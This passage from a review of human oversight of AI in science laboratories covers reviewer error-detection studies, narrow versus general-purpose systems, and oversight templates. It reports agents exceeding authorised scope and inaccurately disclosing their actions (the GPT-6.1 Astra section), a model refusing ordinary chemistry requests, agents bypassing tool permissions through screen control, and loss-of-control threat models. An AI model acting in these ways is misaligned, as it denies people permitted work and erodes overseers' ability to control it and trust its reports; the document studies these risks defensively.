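The teachers caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and objected to 10% of the sound scores. Their agreement ratings would rank a random sound score above a random planted error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so they could tell good output from bad to some extent. In the earlier example, a reviewer with these rates would let through 28 of the 50 errors, and 3.2% of the accepted results would be wrong.

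The study was in education, where experts often disagree about the right score, whereas a scientist checking a calculation has a firmer standard. In other respects the test was easy. The teachers had already formed their own opinions, and Dong and colleagues removed errors that nobody could verify from the video alone. A reviewer who sees an agent's conclusion first, in an unfamiliar subfield, has neither of these advantages.

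*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment much closer to research practice, in which eight machine-learning researchers looked for 36 errors inserted into a paper that an agent had written about its own experiments. All eight received the same paper and code. Four had help from an audit agent, and the other four worked without AI tools, using ordinary aids such as keyword search. With groups this small, only a very large difference between them would be convincing. The inserted errors were written by a language model, which may make them easier for another model to spot than natural errors.

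A laboratory can test its own reviewers the same way, by planting errors. It needs enough of them for a useful estimate, because a reviewer who catches seven out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%. The planted errors should resemble ones the system has made, such as the one-frame shift in the fly data. They also need checking, since Dong and colleagues had to discard eight of the 34 they first planted. Planting errors regularly would also keep reviewers in practice, provided the laboratory removes the errors before anyone uses the results.

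### Explanations that failed to help

Developers often have the system explain its answers to help reviewers, but the results are disappointing. Ding and colleagues cite experiments by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations improved people's ability to separate good advice from bad only under some conditions. In another study they cite, people who did a debugging exercise meant to expose a model's weaknesses relied on the model less overall, but didn't get better at choosing when to rely on it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations in medicine can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

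An explanation gives the reviewer more to read without necessarily making the answer easier to check. If an agent's stated reason for excluding a sample is "contamination", the reviewer still doesn't know whether the sample was contaminated. A link to the abnormal control reading would let them find out. People defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to the same medical review, so making answers easier to verify should help more than making them sound better justified.

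A study of coding agents by Wang and Wang (2026), described by Ding and colleagues, supports this. The agent never completed a full task when people based their feedback only on what its program displayed. Many different bugs can produce the same visible fault, so the feedback couldn't direct the agent to the cause. The agent converged on a solution once the feedback also drew on the code. A scientist who reviews only a finished plot faces a similar problem, and the language-model auditor that saw only finished papers did no better than chance.

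### Illusions of understanding

Catching individual errors doesn't address mistakes shared by a whole field. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that trusted AI tools can lead scientists to produce more but understand less, even when the tools' answers are accurate.

Scientists hope AI will overcome human limits, such as lack of time and bias, in four roles. An "Oracle" would digest the literature and suggest hypotheses, and a "Surrogate" would supply data that are hard to collect, such as simulated survey answers. A "Quant" would analyse datasets too large or complex for people, and an "Arbiter" would judge papers and grant applications.

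That promise makes the tools easy to trust. Nobody understands everything in their own field, so scientists depend on colleagues who know other parts of it. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people trusted AI more for tasks that seemed objective, required deliberation or came with a heavy workload, all of which describe research. Scientists who treat AI as another knowledgeable colleague become prone to three illusions:

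- The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands something better than one does. A biologist might mistake the ability to predict a protein's shape for an understanding of how it folds.
- The illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that one is considering every testable hypothesis, when one is considering only those that AI tools can test.
- The illusion of objectivity is the belief that a tool has no point of view, although its training data and developers gave it one.

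The second and third illusions help hide what Messeri and Crockett call scientific monocultures, in which a few methods and viewpoints crowd out the rest. Two laboratories that check each other's work with the same model may both miss the errors it misses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Messeri and Crockett don't oppose all use of AI in science, but they doubt that better models alone would solve the problem, since people may trust a more capable tool even more.

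In a debate published by Binz, West and colleagues (2025), one group of scientists argues that working with language models isn't fundamentally different from working with human collaborators. Researchers already rely on statisticians and instrument specialists whose work they can't fully check. Scientific American suggests that people will stop noticing AI tools once they become commonplace, as happened with transistors.

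The comparison with colleagues is fair for a single laboratory but works less well for a field, because thousands of laboratories can use the same model and share its mistakes, while human specialists tend to make different ones. The comparison with transistors is poor for systems that choose methods and interpret results, but closer for a thoroughly validated single-task predictor.

The evidence on monocultures is mixed. Ding and colleagues cite one study in which exposure to AI made a group's ideas more diverse without making individuals more creative, and a second study's warning that ideas could become more alike. Messeri and Crockett's article is a conceptual argument supported by research on trust, and it doesn't measure whether understanding has declined in fields that adopted AI. It gives laboratories a good reason to keep some work that doesn't use the same tools, but it doesn't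 estimate how much of that work they need.

### Narrowing the reviewer's choices

Most attempts to improve human judgement leave people to decide when to trust the AI. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) removed that decision with a system that discards the options an AI agent rates as poor and lets the person choose from the rest.

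The agent gives each possible action a, given the current situation, a score q(a), rescaled so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The person may choose any action that satisfies:

q(a) ≥ 1 − ε

The parameter ε sets how much freedom the person has. At 0 only the agent's favourite remains, and at 1 every action is available. If an optimiser gave four experiments scores of 1, 0.96, 0.91 and 0, an ε of 0.1 would leave the scientist with the first three. (The real system adds a small random boost to the scores of all but the best action, which makes average performance change smoothly with ε and helps an algorithm find the best setting.)

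Straitouri and colleagues tested this on 1,600 people recruited online, who played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a forest fire. At each step, the player chose which burning square of a ten-by-ten map to put out. At the best setting of ε, players did 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the agent playing alone. The agent alone was far better than unaided people, so most of the benefit came from ruling out bad moves, but the players' own choices also improved the results slightly.

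The small margin over the agent was statistically significant for settings between 0.08 and 0.12. But choosing the best of many settings with the same data used to measure the margin tends to exaggerate it. Straitouri and colleagues also acknowledge that one toy game may not represent real decisions. The players weren't scientists, and the method needs a list of distinct actions, which open-ended research rarely provides.

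People can't choose an action the agent has wrongly ruled out, which is a drawback for oversight. The method is better suited to a chemist picking the next run from an optimiser's shortlist than to a chemist checking whether the optimiser has gone wrong. A laboratory that adopts it should probably add a "none of these" option and record how often people use it, though the experiment didn't test this option.

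### Giving the reviewer a workable job

Reviewers may also fail because nobody has made clear what they should do. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with a total of 12 people who had experience of marking in computer science or psychology. The three participants in each workshop had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

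Most participants started marking the answers again themselves. They soon realised that they couldn't finish, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. Some then switched to checking only some answers, such as those with full marks or none, unusual ones, and those from students just below the pass mark. One participant who concentrated on preventing unfair fails had a better experience than the others.

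Faas and colleagues identified four needs: understanding one's role, understanding the AI system, contributing something meaningful, and having contact with other people or with the system. The participants then designed interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the button for accepting each answer because the button encouraged them to mark everything. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Others added filters, reminders to take breaks, or a way to sort answers by the system's confidence so that people could start with the lowest. One group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other markers.

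Faas and colleagues used these ideas and an existing theory of job design to derive 12 considerations for designers, on matters such as variety, feedback and workload. The workshops were small, and they didn't measure whether the new interfaces would help people catch more errors. The researchers warn that some features, such as a friendly, human-like assistant, could increase bias.

The participants' first instinct, to mark an answer again without looking at the AI's mark, had some merit because it is the most independent check available. It fails only because it takes too long to do for every answer. A laboratory could have reviewers redo a small random sample of the work before they see the system's answers, and use filters to choose what else to inspect. Redoing the sample would also help reviewers maintain their skills.

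### Adding a second reader

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses, and AI tools make a second review inexpensive. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He didn't count false alarms, which would rise as a laboratory added more tools.

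*To Err Is Human* (2025) measured how often an AI checker raised false alarms about published AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes (83.2%) that the checker reported in 60 papers. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 inserted mistakes. It did better on mistakes in formulas than on mistakes in the text.

Pairing a scientist with an error-detection tool helps more when the two miss different errors. Suppose the scientist catches 70% of errors and the tool catches 71%. If their misses are independent, together they catch about 91%. If the scientist misses every error the tool misses, together they catch only 71%.

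An agent checking its own work is likely to miss errors that come from its own assumptions. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 incorrect programs that agents wrote for finite element analysis, a method for simulating how structures and materials behave. Some of the agents' own tests covered too little or used vague criteria for success. Others relied on the same wrong assumption as the program, so the program passed. Agents did better in an exploratory trial with a separate tester, but the researchers still call for numerical checks with an independent justification.

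People may be better than software at noticing omissions. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that built a simulation from a published paper. The paper had left out a term in one equation, and the agent copied the omission. Automated checks alone didn't reveal it, but extensive testing and human reviewers who were deliberately looking for faults did. This is a single case, but it suggests that software should check the text for inconsistencies and a specialist should look for what is missing. The specialist should read first, because a clean report from the software could lead them to stop looking.

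## How oversight differs for general-purpose models

Most of the methods described so far depend on someone knowing what the system should have done. This is fairly easy for a system with one job, and much harder for a model that will attempt almost any request. The table compares typical examples of the four kinds of system.

| | Single-task predictor | Optimiser | Domain agent | General-purpose agent |
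|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | A prediction that disagrees with a measurement | Missing good settings or trying unsafe ones | An unsound step or conclusion, even if the final number is right | The same, but often nobody has defined sound work for the task |
| Is there a test set? | Usually, from known cases kept out of training | Partly, from past or simulated campaigns | Only if someone writes tasks for the field | Only public benchmarks and tasks the laboratory writes |
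| What it can do | Return one kind of output | Choose settings within a range | Use approved tools and instruments | Run almost any program its permissions allow |
| How updates change it | Only when someone retrains or replaces it | Each result changes its choices, but its search rule stays the same | A new model inside can change any step | A new model can change its behaviour on every task at once |
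| What the user must watch | Unfamiliar inputs and misplaced confidence | The measured quantity, the hazards and the range | Methods, tool choices and unsupported conclusions | All of these, and whether the agent is keeping to its task |

A domain agent's permitted actions can be nearly as narrow as an optimiser's, but it usually contains a general-purpose model, so its errors and its response to updates are closer to those in the last column.

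### Four differences that matter to regulators

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that policymakers designed many of their tools for task-specific systems, and that general-purpose models break the assumptions behind those tools. It identifies four differences between the two kinds of system, which apply to a laboratory to different degrees.

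General-purpose models are hard to write rules for because one model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and check code, and each use carries different risks. The only features all the uses share are technical, such as the amount of computing power used to train the model, and these predict harm poorly.

A laboratory has the same problem if its policy is a list of approved models, because approving a model for "research use" covers both summarizing literature and sending commands to a heater. A rule about an action, such as one that lets only a chemist change the measurement method, applies regardless of which model the system uses, including after an update. Rules about technology are also easy to avoid. Wang and colleagues give the example of European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation,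 which also alter a crop's genes but fell outside the rules. Similarly, if a laboratory banned language models from its instruments, its staff might still run scripts that a language model had written.

The difficulty of evaluation matters most in a laboratory. Wang and colleagues say that people can expect tests of a task-specific system to have a clear target, cover the system's intended uses, and be repeatable by others. None of this holds for a general-purpose model as a whole. Its developers test broad abilities such as reasoning, and those scores are often poor predictors of performance on a particular job, as Mandal and colleagues found with their microscope. But a laboratory can test the model on just the few tasks it needs, which restores much of the clarity, coverage and repeatability of task-specific testing.

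General-purpose models also raise legal concerns that were absent or minor before, including copyright in their output, defamation, and help with chemical or biological weapons. Most of these matter little for an agent that runs a microscope, but weapons-related knowledge is a concern because chemistry and biology laboratories have the materials and equipment to use it. A laboratory that adopts a general-purpose model may therefore need advice from people such as biosafety officers, who would have no reason to review a program that predicts boiling points.

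The last difference is a dispersed supply chain. One company trains the model, another may adapt it, a third builds it into a product, and the laboratory adds its own tools. Wang and colleagues point out that these contributions are hard to separate afterwards, because adapting a model changes it. The immediate problem for a supervisor is diagnosing faults. If an agent suddenly starts excluding too many samples, the cause could be the model, the product or a laboratory script, and nobody can inspect all three. Narrow systems differ less in this respect than they seem to, because most scientists who use AlphaFold didn't build it either.

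### The step that a prompt lets an organisation skip

Relins and Birks (2026) describe a related problem in policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint that hasn't yet been peer reviewed. To build a narrow system, such as one that compares faces, developers have to define the task, collect examples with known answers and measure the errors. These steps produce much of what a supervisor needs, even if nobody was thinking about safety. But an organisation can put a general-purpose model to work by writing a prompt, skip these steps and still get fluent output, so the safety work becomes optional.

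This argument largely applies to laboratories too. A team that trains a classifier to label a fly's leg movements has to label some frames by hand first, and would probably notice that grooming looks like walking. If the team asks an agent for the labels instead, it can have them the same afternoon without anyone looking at a frame. The computational biology team in Passi and Singh's study restored the missing step by writing test tasks, but it could have used the agents without doing so.

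Relins and Birks also argue that having a person review the output makes little sense for analytical work. A narrow tool supplies a score, and the person adds context the tool lacks. But when a general-purpose model writes the whole analysis, the reviewer can find an error only by already knowing the right analysis or by doing the work the model was meant to save.

This is only partly true in science, because checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. An agent may search thousands of candidates for a good catalyst, and a chemist can test its proposal with one experiment. Relins and Birks' argument is much stronger for literature reviews and open-ended interpretation, where no single measurement can show whether the agent has left out something important.

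They recommend pausing the operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have suitable evaluations and findings. A pause across all laboratories would be hard to justify, because a scientist can usually rerun an analysis of stored data, while a mistaken police report can affect someone's liberty before anyone checks it. A better fit for laboratories is their recommendation that organisations prefer a narrow tool whenever the data, methods and expertise to build one are available, and write down the reason when they are not.

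### The safety case for narrow systems

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for limiting AI systems. They are mainly concerned that people could lose control of very capable agents. They argue that an agent needs three properties to pose this danger:

- Affordances are the actions open to it.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others.
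- Intelligence is its knowledge and its ability to reason with it.

Each is a matter of degree, and Bengio and colleagues think that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

A single-task predictor scores low on goal-directedness, breadth of knowledge and affordances. It returns a number or a structure, has no goal in the world, and covers one subject. An optimiser has a goal, such as a high yield, but its knowledge and actions are confined to its search space. A domain agent has a goal and broad knowledge but narrow affordances. A general-purpose agent with wide permissions has a goal, broad knowledge and broad affordances.

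Bengio and colleagues briefly discuss narrow agents, such as a system that runs a drug discovery robot. Developers could train such an agent on limited data or train it to copy part of what a larger model does (distillation), and then restrict its actions to the equipment. They think this might be safe enough if the agent's abilities are sufficiently limited, but they warn that several narrow agents could collude.

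However, their main proposal is a general-purpose system called Scientist AI, which would have broad knowledge and estimate the probability of explanations and answers but pursue no goals. It would still lack one of the three properties. Their argument therefore supports limiting a system's goals and what it can do at least as much as limiting its knowledge. Scientist AI is a research plan, so nobody yet knows whether a capable system would stay free of goals.

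*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives more practical engineering reasons for specialisation. It defines a system as specialised if outside users can ask it to do only a few things. Attackers have fewer ways to manipulate such a system than a model that accepts long, free-form text. A structure predictor accepts only a sequence, whereas an agent that reads web pages takes in whatever strangers have written there.

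Engineers can also give a specialised component only the access it needs, which limits the damage if it fails, and they can test it on its own. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, which computes a short fingerprint of a file. It does one job in a fixed way, so cryptographers have been able to study it for decades, and much software now relies on it.

Thousands of scientists use the same few versions of AlphaFold for the same job, so when one group finds a fault, such as a false structure in a disordered region, the finding is useful to all the others. Two laboratories that give the same general-purpose model different prompts, tools and tasks learn much less from each other's failures. This shared evidence may be the most practical advantage of a narrow system, but it also depends on wide use of a stable tool, so a predictor that one laboratory built for itself doesn't have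 it.

### Misuse and opacity

A narrow system can still help someone who wants to do harm, because a tool that designs proteins or predicts toxicity does the same calculation whatever the user intends. The argument about goals and affordances concerns accidents in which the AI system pursues the wrong goal, so it does not address deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use even their goal-free system to design biological weapons.

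A narrow tool is harder to guard in one respect, because it receives only a sequence or a structure, which may look the same in a vaccine project and a dangerous one. A general-purpose model receives the conversation, and its developers can train it to refuse some requests, though such refusals can also obstruct ordinary work, as some of the chemistry tests below show. Protection for a biological design tool has to come mainly from outside the tool, through access controls, request logs, and human review of designs before anyone makes them. Bengio and colleagues also suggest having a separate AI system estimate the chance that a question or answer would cause harm and withhold the answer if that chance is too high.

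A narrow neural network can also be as opaque as a general one. Nobody can explain from AlphaFold's internal numbers why it predicted a particular structure for a protein. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that narrow systems can be this opaque, since they count a system with trillions of parameters as specialised if it offers a single service. They would like developers to write precise specifications and prove that software meets them, but they concede that this works poorly for systems that learn from data.

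Narrow models are easier to check from outside. Masters and colleagues couldn't see AlphaFold 3's reasoning, but they could disrupt a binding site and observe that the model often still placed the ligand there. They could do this hundreds of times because every case had the same form and they knew roughly what ought to happen. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn, however, that excessive specialisation can leave a tool useless outside the exact setting its makers had in mind. For a predictor, that means a narrower applicability domain and more inputs on which its output can't be trusted.

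### Do specialised systems give better answers?

If general-purpose models give better answers, choosing a narrow system for the sake of oversight means accepting weaker scientific results. Findings from 2025 and 2026 are mixed, partly because researchers use "specialised" to mean either a single-task predictor or a language model trained further on scientific material.

*S1-Omni* (2026), a paper by the developers of a science model, compares that model with single-task predictors and two general-purpose models (GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 48 properties of molecules and materials. According to its tables, the best single-task predictor beat both general-purpose models on 46 of the 48. The exceptions were how long a drug stays in the body and whether a particular liver enzyme breaks it down.

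Some of the errors seem to come more from misunderstanding the question than from not knowing the chemistry. On one solubility benchmark, which uses a logarithmic scale, the specialist's error was about 0.5 units, Gemini's was 19 and GPT-5.5's was 68. An error of 19 units is a factor of ten billion billion. The error measure gives extra weight to large misses, so a few answers in the wrong units or format could produce such figures. A single-task predictor can't make that mistake, because its developers fixed the units during training.

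Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*, got nearly the opposite result by changing the conditions. Their test assumed that a laboratory had measured only 60 molecules, which is realistic for a new project. They gave newer general-purpose models the structures and measured values of these molecules in a prompt and asked for predictions about 40 others. They also used the 60 molecules to adapt 11 chemical models that had learned from large collections of molecular structures. They repeated the test 15 times with different splits of the data.

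The scores below are R² for the first five properties:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The last row is a yes-or-no question whose score is scaled the same way.

| Property | GPT-6 Astra | Best chemical model |
|---|---|---|
| Total internal energy | 0.99 | 0.67 |
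| Energy of the lowest empty orbital | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Energy of dissolving in water | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Solubility in water | 0.92 | −4.66 |
| Preference for fat over water | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Inhibition of the enzyme BACE1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

At a score of 0.60, the typical error is still 63% of the error from guessing the average (the square root of 0.40), so GPT-6 Astra isn't accurate on every property even though it leads. The score of −4.66 is far worse than guessing the average and shows how badly adaptation can go wrong with so few examples.

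GPT-6 Astra's lead over the chemical models shrinks as labelled data accumulate. For the orbital energy, it scored 0.93 with 1,000 labelled molecules, and the best chemical model scored 0.91. With 10,000, a chemical model reached 0.97. Ostarkov and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra with that many, and they note that very long lists become impractical for a prompted model.

Memorisation is a serious worry because all six benchmarks are public. To test for it, the researchers shuffled the values attached to the 60 examples. A model that learned only from the examples should then fail, but the general-purpose models often still did well. They might have memorised the answers, or they might have ignored nonsensical examples and relied on general chemical knowledge, as a chemist would. The test can't distinguish these explanations. A laboratory can run a better test by using its own unpublished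 measurements.

Claude Opus 5.5 also refused some requests about compounds' solubility, their tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water, and enzyme inhibition. A refusal is at least visible, but it would leave gaps in the results of a screening process built around the model.

The researchers also tested an older method, in which they described each molecule with standard hand-designed descriptors and passed these to a model pretrained on tables of data. It scored 0.86 for the energy of dissolving and 0.70 for the orbital energy, ahead of every selected chemical model in the table above but behind GPT-6 Astra. A scientist can also see which of a new molecule's descriptors fall outside the known range, so a small laboratory might accept the lower accuracy.

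For language models with extra scientific training, the evidence is even more mixed:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026): questions about experimental evidence, including images | Four science-trained models averaged 25.0%, and 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3% |
| *FrontierMat* (2026): problems in materials research | Extra training raised one open model from 36.7% to 55.4%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% |
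| *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026): predicting a protein's enzyme class | A large, broad science model scored 72.7, and a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data scored 19.8 |
| *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026): tasks in chemistry, biology and materials | A broad science model matched or beat specialists on 26 of 33 tasks |

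The first comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, since the models also differed in size and training. In the materials test, the difference between the adapted model and GPT-6 Astra is within the margin of error. Developers ran the last two comparisons on their own models. In astronomy, *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that strong general-purpose models answered Olympiad-style questions most accurately. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) takes the opposite view, that smaller specialised models often outperform large general ones.

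El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a statistical reason why generality can help, although they favour specialisation. Suppose a scientist measures k unrelated quantities, where k is at least three, each with a standard error of one unit. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, z. Charles Stein showed that the scientist can do better on average by multiplying every measurement by the same factor:

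1 − (k − 2) / (sum of all the z²)

For measurements of 1, 1, 2, −1 and 3, the sum of squares is 16, so each measurement is multiplied by 1 − 3/16, or about 0.81. Data about one quantity therefore improve the estimates of the others, but the improvement is guaranteed only for the total error. The measurement of 3 becomes an estimate of about 2.4, which is worse if the true value is 3. Similarly, a general model can be better across many tasks but worse on the one task a laboratory needs.

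The results suggest, as a rough rule, that a frontier general-purpose model may well predict a numerical property better than a specialised one when a laboratory has about a hundred measurements or fewer. With thousands, a single-task predictor is usually at least as good, cheaper to run and easier to keep unchanged. Extra scientific training for a language model is harder to recommend on oversight grounds. Wang and colleagues would still class the resulting model as general-purpose, so the laboratory faces the same oversight difficulties and may not get better answers.

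Ostarkov and colleagues' experiment also shows that a general-purpose model can do a narrow job. They gave it a fixed prompt, a list of structures and one property to predict, and held back the known answers as a test set. Used this way, the model's error rate can be measured, and conformal prediction works on the model as on any other predictor. A laboratory could start this way and train its own predictor once it has enough data.

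### What the domain wrapper removes

Most domain agents, like the one in Toronto, are hybrids of a general-purpose model and a wrapper, meaning the prompts, tools, permissions and checks that fit the model to one field. Relins and Birks would treat every hybrid as a general-purpose system, even if the model does only one step in a longer process, because "the distinction must follow the model, not the wrapper". For example, if a language model extracts reaction temperatures from papers and a conventional predictor learns from them, any temperature the language model misreads becomes part of the predictor's training data. The predictor's tests may not reveal the error if the test data contain the same mistakes.

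The rule is a sound warning, but it doesn't account for how much a wrapper can do. A wrapper can eliminate some failures and make others easier to notice, while a third group comes from the model itself.

| Failure | What a good wrapper does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Using a forbidden instrument or file | Blocks the request | Poor use of permitted ones |
| Malformed request | Rejects it before anything runs | A valid request with the wrong value |
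| Different calculation each time | Runs a fixed, validated tool | Choosing the wrong tool or settings |
| False report of the work | Keeps a separate log for comparison | The false report, if nobody compares them |
| Misreading evidence | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| Change of behaviour after an update | Locks the version, if the provider allows it | The need to retest when that version retires |

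The microscope experiment gives direct evidence about the right-hand column. When Mandal and colleagues kept the same wrapper but swapped the model, the error rate and the most common mistake both changed. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a well-tested wrapper will perform as well with a different model, even a supposedly better one.

An agent may also be able to bypass a wrapper. Zhu and Cai recommend that agents use structured tools where possible and control the screen with a mouse and keyboard only when they must. If the permissions and records for the tools don't also cover screen control, an agent that is denied an operation through a tool may still be able to perform it through a menu.

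An agent's access often matters more than how narrow its subject is. Zhu and Cai suggest that a laboratory agent limited to approved procedures and backed by physical interlocks may deserve more trust than an apparently harmless office agent with open access to networks and passwords. Relins and Birks' rule would put both in one category. A supervisor does better to assess the model's habits separately from what the wrapper lets those habits affect.

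### Agents that exceeded their authorised scope

A laboratory wrapper has to withstand the kind of failures that OpenAI reported in 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the company disclosed cases in which its agents accessed government websites and other systems in ways that researchers said they should not have.

In September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of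 staying within scope and authorisation".

The same model had improved in another way. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles. A laboratory that measured only how many tasks an agent finished might have considered this model an upgrade.

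The public evidence is thin, consisting of OpenAI's statements and press reports about them, with no published rates, and the tests weren't of laboratory agents. But common methods of oversight are vulnerable to the two faults. A supervisor who approves limits once relies on the agent to stay within them or on software to stop it, and one who reads the agent's summary instead of the log relies on the summary being true. A predictor that only returns a structure can't have either fault, because it has no permissions to exceed and writes no account of its work.

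GPT-6.1 Astra was also due to go into Codex, one of the two coding agents that the computational biology laboratory tested. A laboratory that lets such a product update automatically could end up with a less obedient agent without changing its own software.

Laboratories should therefore test scope separately from scientific performance. A laboratory could give the agent a task that it can't finish within its permissions, such as an analysis that needs a file it isn't allowed to open, and run the test in a sandbox with nothing valuable in reach. It would record whether the agent stops and asks, looks for a way around the limit, or claims to have finished. It should repeat the test after every change of model and compare the agent's report with an independent log each time. An agent that asks for permission more often will finish fewer jobs overnight, so before looking at the completion rate,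 the laboratory should decide how many interruptions it can accept.

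## Dividing responsibility among developers, laboratories and regulators

A scientist who is good at spotting errors may still be unable to prevent them, because other people decide most of what the scientist can see and do. The developer decides when to change the model, a software company decides which steps appear on the screen, and the laboratory's managers decide how many hours to allow for checking.

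When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" because the agent would ask before taking consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any point. Passi and Singh cite the announcement as an example of relying on the user to keep the system safe.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper cited by Passi and Singh, Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure that they had little power to prevent. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

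Suppose a postdoctoral researcher supervises an agent that analyses spectra. The provider updates the underlying model, and the new version starts discarding weak signals as noise. The screen shows only a progress bar and a summary. The researcher has 15 minutes to review the summary and approves it, as the laboratory's procedure requires. Six months later, another group can't reproduce the result, and hers is the only name on the record. If the investigation stops there, the update, the uninformative screen and the 15-minute limit all remain in place for the next researcher.

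It is fair to blame a researcher for missing an error if she had the full log, enough time and the authority to reject the analysis, but didn't look.

### What builders and deployers owe the user

Passi and Singh divide the responsibility between builders, who make an agent, and deployers, the organisations that decide where and how people use it.

One proposal is for developers to make outputs traceable and explain how each setting affects the agent's behaviour, so that users don't have to learn by trial and error. The information displayed should suit the user and the task. An expert doing high-stakes work may need to see every tool call, while a novice may do better with alerts and a short summary.

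Deployers have three main duties:

- They should secure audit rights before adopting a product, including access to the logs of any incident, permission for an independent assessment, and terms for how long the vendor keeps data.
- They should give overseers time, training and authority, and name the people who can halt an agent, revoke its passwords, order a rerun or contest a result.
- They should arrange oversight at several levels, with controls for users, reviews within teams, and audits across the organisation.

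Deployers also need to decide in advance what counts as an incident. Passi and Singh would count security breaches and also damage to the science, such as a departure from the agreed method or a result that nobody can reproduce. By that definition, the agent that used one fly to represent a group caused an incident, even though its answer passed the test.

The division is less clear in practice. Liu and colleagues in Toronto built their own wrapper and then used it, so they had both sets of duties for that part of the system. A small laboratory also has little bargaining power with a large model provider and may not get the audit rights it wants, but it can still save every request and response without a special contract. Passi and Singh haven't tested whether organisations that follow their recommendations catch more failures.

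### A framework for assigning the work

A 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, produced a more detailed way to divide the work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

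Oversight can achieve this in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to notice bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone, reliably enough that the person and the system together do better than either alone.

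The framework separates oversight from the task itself, which includes the people who carry it out with the AI system. It divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs as they appear. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many outputs and can retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce regulations and contracts. In every layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene if necessary. One person can have roles in several layers, and an overseer who can't fix a problem can pass it to another layer.

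Gaube and colleagues also list five preconditions. The relevant information has to reach the overseers, who have to notice it and interpret it correctly. They must then have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a suitable action must be possible in the time available.

### The template applied to an imagined laboratory

The framework comes with a template for documenting who does what. Suppose a university laboratory uses a domain agent to improve the yield of a reaction in a small automated reactor. The agent chooses the temperature, reaction time and amount of catalyst within approved limits, and runs up to 40 experiments a night. It estimates each yield from a chromatogram, using a general-purpose model that the laboratory rents. The main risks are an overheated reactor, wasted material and a wrong conclusion about the best conditions. The agent is known to sometimes measure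 the wrong peak.

The laboratory could fill in the oversight part of the template like this:

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches | The duty chemist | An automation engineer and a senior chemist | A departmental safety officer outside the project |
| What they see | Temperature, pressure, and a reference sample after every tenth run | Weekly trends, refused requests, overrides and the model's version | Approved limits, every change to them, and incident reports |
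| When they act | The reference reading moves by more than 5%, or an alarm sounds | The model changes, or the duty chemist pauses three runs in a week | Someone changes a limit without approval |
| What they may do | Pause the run, shut it down safely or reject a result | Change the tools, restore an earlier model or withdraw results | Suspend the system or order an outside review |
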